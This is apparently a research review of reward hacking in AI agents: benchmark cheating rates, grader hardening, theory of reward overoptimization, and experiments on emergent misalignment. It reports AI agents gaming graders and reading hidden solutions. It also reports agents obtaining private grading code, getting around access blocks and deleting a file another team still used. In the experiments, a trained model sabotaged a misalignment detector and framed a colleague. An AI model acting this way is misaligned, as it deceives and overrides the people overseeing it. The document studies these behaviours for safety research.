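The average over all four was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. How often a model used one loophole was a poor predictor of how often it used another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but read the hidden solution in only 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs.

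In separate experiments with five of the models, most cheated more as the games got harder. Forbidding cheating reduced the rate but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less. Three of the models also played ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, even though it received no training between games.

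The program records a hack whenever a model opens the hidden file, so its count is exact but doesn't distinguish a model that copies the answer from one that opens the file out of something like curiosity. The program also misses any loophole that the designers didn't know about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, August 2026) applied the method to more realistic command-line tasks, partly to test whether a prompt can prevent exploits that its writer didn't anticipate.

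### Small worlds with a hidden score

Another approach scores each episode twice, with an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. Several of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, work this way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the puzzles to four language models.

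In one puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a square that makes every plant look watered, a simple form of sensor tampering. GPT-5-mini got an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, which suggests that it used the square. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

A gap between the two scores doesn't always mean gaming, though. In a puzzle with a supervisor who is sometimes absent, the models took a forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present. These models probably failed to infer that the shortcut was forbidden, since the prompts deliberately left out the goal and the rules.

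The same problem can make a model look better than it is. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score on a puzzle about not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao tested models in a boat race modeled on the CoastRunners problem. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, while the Thinking version reached 48.42 without that instruction. Training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward widened the gap between their observed and hidden scores, because the models settled into a rewarding routine before they had found the safer one.

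### Current rates, and what they say about training

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the range: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

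The ranking near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for this kind of uncertainty to explain.

Not every case involves a grader. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or defeat the purpose of a task. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. (Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but says it pays for its public ones itself.)

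These rates are limited evidence about training because none of the tests gives the model a reward. METR treats cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat for reward in training, where the tasks are presumably similar. That seems likely, but the rates don't show which reward trained the model to cheat or whether the training tasks had the same loopholes.

A low rate is even harder to interpret. The developer may have closed the loopholes in its training environments or taught the model to follow users' intentions, or it may have penalized only the cheating that a monitor could see, as in Ward's arithmetic puzzles. METR warned in 2025 that if blatant cheating stopped, people would need to check more carefully for subtle cheating.

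A cheating rate of even 0.8% could matter during training. Suppose that every question in a run like R1-Zero's, with 32 groups of 16 attempts per step, had a loophole and 0.8% of attempts used it. About 12% of the groups, or roughly four per step, would contain at least one cheat that training could reinforce. Anthropic has trained a reward hacker on purpose to study whether a model that learns to cheat this way also behaves worse elsewhere.

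### Using a weaker model to repair the grader

In 2025 METR suggested that developers who detect a hack should patch the scoring code instead of punishing the model. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automated such patching in October 2026 (*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*).

Three frontier models were told to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without being shown the grading code. They found ways to cheat on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare models, 47 of 89 tasks had a loophole.

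The first step in the fix is to separate the grader from the agent. The agent works in one sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. When it finishes, only the files the task calls for go to a fresh sandbox that holds the tests. Software makes an initial list of those files by running a reference solution and recording which files it changes.

A weaker model, the hacker, then tries to earn the reward without doing the task. To make up for its weakness, it can read but not edit the grading code. When it succeeds, another model, the fixer, proposes a change to the grading code, the agent's workspace or the list of files. The change takes effect only if a reviewer finds that it doesn't weaken the tests or alter the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a model can solve the task afresh without hints. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, and the cycle continues until it finds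 no more exploits or the budget runs out.

Separation alone wasn't enough in one task, which was to fix a bug in an astronomy library. The first list of files covered the whole project folder, so an agent could submit its own tests with its fix and replace the real ones. The loop narrowed the list to the one file that the fix had to change.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then told three stronger models to cheat on them. Each cell in the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the original tasks, after separation, and after the full repair.

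| Attacker | Cheating, grading code hidden | Cheating, grading code visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 89.9% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 91.2% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 94.4% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 78.4% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 81.4% → 79.1% |

Moving the tests to another machine more than halved Sol and Opus 5's success at gaming the grader when they couldn't see the grading code, but made little difference when they could. An attacker that knows what the tests check doesn't need to tamper with them, because it can write something that passes without doing the job, like the fake Fibonacci function. Moving the tests doesn't prevent this, because they still cover too little.

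Repeating the cycle worked better than making a single repair. After one repair based on up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version, attacks by Opus 5 with the code in view still succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Skipping the checks on that single repair lowered the attack success rate to 72.5%, but honest success fell to 83.0%, so the repair had started to reject legitimate work.

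Luna could already solve all 102 tasks, and each had a known honest solution. A developer training a frontier model will want tasks that no weaker model can solve, and the last two checks may be impossible to run on those. Sol also judged which attacks, including its own, counted as hacks.

### Can isolation and hardening keep up?

The argument that developers can keep agents from reaching their graders is that the July failures had ordinary causes, all of which a developer can fix. OpenAI's agents shared a software system, many had impossible tasks, and someone had left working login details exposed on the internet. AISI's staff had built its systems to withstand such attempts, and the systems withstood one.

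Hardening a grader also doesn't require a model stronger than the one in training, whereas the best AI judges seem to require one. A developer can give the same weak model more computing power, and in Zeng's experiment, Opus 5's success at cheating with the grading code in view fell at every stage measured. In ordinary training, nobody tells the policy to cheat or shows it the grading code. The figures of 8% to 12% with the code hidden are therefore closer to what a developer would face, and even those come from models told to cheat.

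The counterargument is that the grading code may not stay hidden. After the full repair, seeing the code raised Opus 5's success rate from 12.1% to 63.1%, so an agent pursuing a high score has a strong incentive to find out how its grader works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to do this. Five other agents later obtained private grading code from OpenAI.

Blocking one route can also push agents toward another. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its agents used other commands to get around the block. Rogero concludes that preventing every form of cheating usually isn't feasible. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face as agents become more capable. Cheating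 is even harder to prevent when many agents work together. On the message board, agents pooled their findings, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have got as far.

The hardening loop has a related weakness. It stops when the weaker model finds no new exploits or runs out of budget, so a stronger model or one with a larger budget may still find some. The three attackers in Zeng's study were stronger than Luna, but nobody can test a repaired grader against models that don't exist yet.

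For program checks, the results so far favor doing both without fully trusting either. Developers can also remove some of the motive to cheat by making sure tasks are solvable. The OpenAI agents that started the cheating usually had impossible tasks, and so did the model that tried to break into AISI's systems. Zeng's method tests whether a task is still solvable before the loop begins, and a developer could do the same for any task with a known solution.

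Other reward sources gain less, because no sandbox can keep a policy's text from its judge or a health assistant from its user.

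## How a small error in a reward grows under training

A grader can make mistakes even when no agent can tamper with it. Test suites pass some wrong patches, and reward models favor some empty phrases. Developers can rarely remove every such error, so it matters whether a nearly correct reward is also nearly safe to train on.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) borrows a list of four ways this can happen. A high score may partly reflect luck. The policy may move to outputs where the score no longer tracks quality, such as ever longer answers. The score may depend on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Or a capable policy may manipulate the measure on purpose.

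Random error in a score does limited harm by itself. Suppose the score is quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. Each extra point of score then still corresponds to 0.8 extra points of quality on average. Quality falls as the score rises only if there is some other problem besides this noise.

### Whether a reward can be gamed at all

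*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the reward used in training a proxy for the true reward, which measures what the designers want. The pair is "hackable" if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom, a set of rooms that scores higher than another is never worth less to the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

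The robot has only eight possible choices, but a language model has a continuous range of policies, because training can raise or lower the probability of each output by any amount. This makes safety much harder to achieve. Suppose the true value of a full solution is 1, a partial solution 0.5 and a failure 0, and the proxy assigns them 1, 0.4 and 0. The proxy ranks the three outputs correctly. But a model that always gives the partial solution has a proxy score of 0.4 and a true value of 0.5, while a model that solves the task fully 45% of the time and otherwise fails gets 0.45 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

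Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. If policies can vary their probabilities freely, an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if only policies close to the best are considered. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the theorem about finite lists, which as originally stated fails if the list contains only two policies, for example.

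The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They apply to any source of reward, whether a test suite or a reward model. However, they show only that a harmful improvement in score exists, and training may never find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and conclude that developers have to restrict the possible policies or limit the optimization.

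### One checker on an easy task and a hard one

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimization. With β as the penalty's weight instead of its inverse, Shapira and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and a smaller β means harder optimization. The formula multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and scales the results to add up to 1.

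Training on a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same number. The ratio of correct answers to cheats among passing outputs therefore stays the same as in the starting model, while failing outputs disappear.

Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and one kind of cheat. On an easier prompt, 20% of the starting model's attempts are correct and 1% are cheats. On a harder prompt, 0.1% are correct and 1% are cheats.

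| Penalty weight β | Easier prompt: correct | Easier prompt: cheats | Harder prompt: correct | Harder prompt: cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 5% | 6% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 9% | 91% |

Under strong optimization, about 95% (20/21) of the model's answers to the easier prompt end up correct, while about 91% (1/1.1) of its answers to the harder prompt are cheating. The same checker is used for both, and it judges 99% of the starting model's attempts correctly on each prompt. Hard tasks favor gaming because honest successes are rare, but developers need hard tasks to teach a model anything new.

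The formula describes an ideal end point for each prompt separately. Under it, correct answers become more common on both prompts, as they always do when the reward is right-or-wrong and never rejects a correct answer. Actual training can do worse, partly because one set of parameters serves every prompt and partly because many rewards aren't right-or-wrong.

### Where quality peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used "gold" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

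They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps going up. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.1, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold score would be back where it started. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

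Larger proxy models had a smaller b for both methods, so the gold score declined more gently. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 it did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance despite the difference in size. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

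These curves cover only learned reward models, and they leave out the errors of the people a reward model learns from. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning curve fits those methods too.

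How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data supports the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further adds risk but no achievable gain. Data also has sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

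The derivation assumes that the true values of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, which is a big simplification. But the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Like the curves it extends, it covers rewards learned from comparisons, not rewards based on test suites or profits.

### Errors with no ceiling

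A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward sometimes contains enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly.

Suppose the starting model has a one in a million chance of writing a worthless answer that scores 1,000, and a one in a trillion chance of writing one that scores 1,000,000. Training could raise the chance of the 1,000-point answer to 1%, which adds about 10 points to the average score at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Or it could raise the chance of the million-point answer to one in 100,000, which also adds about 10 points but at a divergence of only about 0.00015. By exploiting ever larger errors, a policy can reach any average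 score with almost no KL penalty. Nearly all its answers would be the same as before, so its true value would hardly change.

This advantage disappears when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error of size t were e⁻ᵗ, both changes would have a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

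The researchers tested two public reward models on random text and on text from a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models would badly overrate. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search every possible string, so there may be one that the model overrates even more.

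Light tails therefore can't fully explain why RLHF works, or why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models depend on true value, which would violate the other condition of their reassuring theorem. For example, whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse.

The result applies to any source whose score has no upper limit. Trading profits have heavy tails, which a right-or-wrong check can't have. Capping the profits, as the first version of Trading-R1 did, avoids the problem but leaves the agent indifferent to how far a gain or loss exceeds the cap. The theorem shows only that a bad policy exists. An agent learning by trial and error is unlikely ever to sample a one-in-a-trillion answer unless it can work out in advance that the answer would score well.

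### Agreement that holds only at the start

Designers usually choose a reward because it correlates with their goal in ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this correlation in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward across the behavior of a base policy, such as the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy makes the true reward lower than the base policy's.

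In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which is reasonable because when humans drive, faster traffic also means shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

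$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards, r is the correlation, and χ² is another measure of distance from the base policy. For outputs sampled from the new policy, χ² is the average ratio of their probability under the new policy to their probability under the base policy, minus 1. The bound holds for any reward source, as long as the new policy only produces outputs that the base policy could also produce.

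The checker in the two-prompt example has a correlation of 0.97 with correctness on the easier prompt but only 0.30 on the harder one. Under strong optimization, the bound guarantees at least 80% correct answers on the easier prompt and 4.7% on the harder one. The exact results were 95% and 9%. The bound is therefore conservative, but it reflects the difference between the prompts, which cannot be seen from the checker's 99% accuracy.

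The theorem also suggests using χ² divergence as the penalty instead of KL divergence. KL penalizes the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, while χ² penalizes the ratio itself, so it is much harsher on outputs that the base policy almost never produced. The usual KL penalty also compares the two policies' choices at each step, which can miss the effect of small changes that add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's choices while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalized differences between the situations the two policies reached.

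In the diabetes simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy and −599.0 after training without a penalty. Training with the usual KL penalty, which applies only to actions, gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. A χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6. For a language model writing single answers, penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing situations and actions together, and χ² beat KL only slightly (16.94 against 16.81, from a starting score of 16.37). Agents that act over many steps should be closer to the diabetes case. However, the penalty weight for each method was the one that gave the best true reward, and a developer wouldn't have the true reward to make that choice.

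### Training on a checker that sees two digits of twelve

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies false positives from a fixed right-or-wrong checker in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its theory assumes that training follows the exact direction that raises the pass rate fastest, with no KL penalty, and that the checker passes every correct answer.

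They divide outputs into correct answers (G), cheats that pass (H) and rejected outputs (N). For each group there is a direction s in which changing the model's parameters makes that group more likely fastest. If q is the share of cheats among passing outputs, that share grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when the change that favors correct answers over failures also favors cheats over correct answers. For instance, learning to produce the right format might help the cheat more. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so cheats that are already common tend to reinforce themselves. In the simplest case, with one possible output of each kind, the more common of the two passing outputs grows relative to the other. Training would then end with more than 95% correct answers on the easier prompt and more than 91%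 cheats on the harder one.

A growing share of cheats doesn't always mean fewer correct answers, because the pass rate is rising too. Correct answers become less common only when the shift toward cheats outweighs the gain from passing more often.

The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so the model could cheat by copying the hint and pass with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and failures.

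It then trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 20 rounds of 16 answers each. The pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. Applied to the overall averages, the KL-regularized formula predicts that the share of correct answers would instead have risen to about 44%, because the ratio of correct answers to cheats would have stayed the same.

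A developer watching this run would have seen only a rising score. Moya and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the only evidence is the training record, meaning the prompts, answers, scores and parameter updates. A checker with false positives produces exactly the same record as a perfect checker that accepts the same outputs, so no monitor can distinguish them using the record alone. The argument also applies to any other source that gives a fixed yes-or-no verdict, including an AI judge. It doesn't apply to a monitor that knows something about the task, such as a programmer who can see that a function is fake.

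The proposed remedy is to check whether some of the answers that pass are really correct. The method uses the cheats this uncovers to estimate which change to the model would make cheating more common. It removes the part of that change that would affect the pass rate and, after each normal update, moves the model in the opposite direction to the rest.

When every passing answer was audited, the model finished at 97.2% correct. When a quarter were audited, or about 72 answers per run, it finished at 95.2%. A simpler version that didn't protect the pass rate finished slightly higher, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter audited, but it learned more slowly at first. After five rounds with full audits, it was 65.6% correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0% for the version that protected the pass rate.

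These results come from a tiny task with a cheat printed in every prompt, and the audits were always right. Auditing a bug fix takes a skilled programmer much longer than comparing 12 digits. Still, so few audits were enough here that developers could probably do something similar where reliable auditors exist.

### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects. It gives the policy nothing to exploit, because it doesn't reward a wrong answer. If the checker on the easier prompt allowed no cheats but rejected half of the correct answers for their format, the policy would still end up near 100% correct under strong optimization, with all its correct answers in the accepted format. False negatives do slow learning and make the policy lose some good solutions.

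False negatives do more damage when cheats also pass, because cheats then make up a larger share of the rewarded answers. If the checker rejected half of the correct answers on the harder prompt, the result would be about 95% cheating instead of 91%. If it rejected all of them, only cheats would pass, as on the impossible tasks where OpenAI's agents started to cheat in July.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it repeats. Suppose that instead of always passing one particular cheat, the checker passes any wrong answer to the harder prompt at random, 1% of the time. Its error rate is about the same as before. But a wrong answer now receives an average reward of only 0.01, while a correct one receives 1, so at β = 0.1 the formula gives about 95% correct answers instead of 9%. A short run could still reinforce some of the wrong answers that pass, since these outnumber correct answers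 ten to one at first. But no wrong answer passes reliably when the model repeats it, whereas the fake Fibonacci function passes every time.

Auditing only the answers that pass can't reveal false negatives, which are correct answers that the checker rejects. Moya and colleagues point out that if training suppresses these faster than it promotes the correct answers the checker accepts, total correctness could fall even as cheating declines. To detect this, a developer would also have to audit some rejected answers.

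## Whether learning to game a reward changes a model's conduct in other tasks

If a model has learned only to trick one checker, the developer can solve the problem by repairing that checker and training again. But the model may also have learned to look for tricks wherever it is scored, or to behave badly more generally. In that case, the choice of a test suite, an AI judge or a market as the source of reward could matter less than how often the model earned reward by cheating and what it learned from doing so.

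### Christiano's warning and Turner's argument

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with people powerless to stop them. He puts the risk at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

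*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training on human ratings gives a model an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the Claude agent that made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he also said that models can detect when they are being tested and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want. In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

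Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the main argument for expecting less change in other tasks. In Turner's account, reward shapes a model without necessarily becoming its goal, because reward only determines how strongly training reinforces what the model just did. If the model was working through a list of primes when it scored 1, training strengthens working through lists of primes.

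Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify if it chose collecting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without the reward. Turner later added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO. On this account, cheating by language models does not refute the essay, because a model that writes the fake Fibonacci function has learned to write special cases for the tests and may not be pursuing a high score.

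The argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking, though. Language models learn what graders are from the text they are first trained on. If a model's reasoning involves its grader when it produces a high-scoring answer, the update presumably strengthens reasoning about graders.

A model that learned to cheat on coding tests may have picked up only a local habit, in which case it should cheat on similar tests and otherwise behave as before. If it has instead learned to pursue its score, it should misbehave wherever misbehaving seems likely to raise it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes something close to this as "portable proxy optimization", a general tendency to organize behavior around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards. A third possibility is that cheating gives the model a worse character, which would show even when no score is at stake.

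### Cheating on Anthropic's own coding tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the study that most of this debate refers to. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt its design at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic team first told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit before the tests could run. The model learned this from synthetic documents in one version of the experiment and from its prompt in another. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. Finally, they ran six tests for misconduct unrelated to the coding tasks.

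On the other tests, the models that had learned to cheat reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. After ordinary RLHF, the model appeared aligned in chat but remained misaligned in programming work.

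Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misconduct. Earlier experiments produced it by training models to imitate insecure code. Golechha and colleagues suggest that it happens when a model's view of itself changes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". Models' training text associates cheating with dishonesty, so reinforcing cheating may also strengthen dishonesty.

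The Anthropic team tested a remedy suggested by that explanation, called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that the shortcut was permitted. The model still learned the shortcut, but taking it no longer meant disobeying anyone. Of the remedies the team tried, this one prevented the wider misconduct most reliably. Strictly forbidding the cheats increased the misconduct, presumably because a model that cheated anyway was also learning to disobey.

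This is the best evidence that the reward source alone doesn't determine how a model behaves in other tasks. The tests and the cheats were the same with and without the inoculation prompt, yet a sentence or two of instructions changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The source still matters because it affects how often cheating is rewarded. The commentary *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect was roughly half as large when the cheats worked only half the time.

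### Three attempts to reproduce the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so other teams have tried similar experiments with open models. Their results differ a good deal.

Jose and Stastny got the clearest confirmation. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect, and described the available cheats in the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO in five separate runs for each version of the prompt. As a control, they trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

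Each model's misconduct score, from 0 to 1, was the average of ten measures. Eight came from conversations in which an AI auditor probed for bad behavior. Another tested whether the model would act against a plan to monitor it, and the last tested whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Their misconduct rose as they began cheating, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

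Golechha and colleagues found a less consistent effect in four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, most of which learned to cheat. The highest average misconduct rate they reported was 8.6% when only the prompt described the cheats, and 14.8% when the model had also learned about them from documents. One model that had learned about them only from documents averaged 12.8%, almost entirely because it framed the colleague in 65% of attempts. Its rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

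Some of the disagreement may come from how misconduct was measured. The original tests sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or a philosophical discussion as misconduct, so Golechha and colleagues used a stricter AI judge. They also found that the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so some of the final misconduct in those models didn't come from rewarded cheating.

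The strongest contrary evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026). They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of hackable coding tasks without telling them that cheats existed. Both models discovered cheats by trial and error. GPT-OSS often wrote something like "let's cheat" before doing so, and it found a trick that worked on nearly every task, replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

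The cheating carried over to new tasks, including a chess game against a strong computer opponent, but less than Yudelson and Ivanov had expected. The models often tried one exploit and then gave up, even when a little exploration would have revealed a better one. They scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

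Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding an emphatic instruction never to cheat. The models cheated less for a while and then resumed cheating, but showed no sign of wider misconduct. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that strict prompts against cheating made such misconduct worse.

| Model | How it learned about the cheats | Misconduct on other tests | What changing the prompt did |
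|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model (2025) | Documents or prompt | Broad | Permission largely prevented it, and a strict ban made it worse |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear increase | Permission largely prevented it |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, prompt or both | Inconsistent, mostly in two scenarios | Permission had no clear benefit |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Trial and error | Almost none | A strict ban made no lasting difference |

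One explanation is that describing the cheats beforehand teaches a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait, perhaps a villain's. A model that finds the same tricks on its own may learn only what Yudelson and Ivanov call a toolkit. They can't confirm this, because their training also differed in other ways and may not have been long enough. Both models were capable of broad misconduct, since imitating bad examples produced it.

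The toolkit result fits Turner's argument well, but ordinary training data surely contains many descriptions of reward hacking by now, which makes the result less reassuring.

### The model trained on 80 hackable environments

Anthropic's next experiment, in August 2026, was closer to how a frontier model is trained. The company trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments that it knew were hackable. It considers the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what its normal training might produce without its efforts to prevent and detect hacks.

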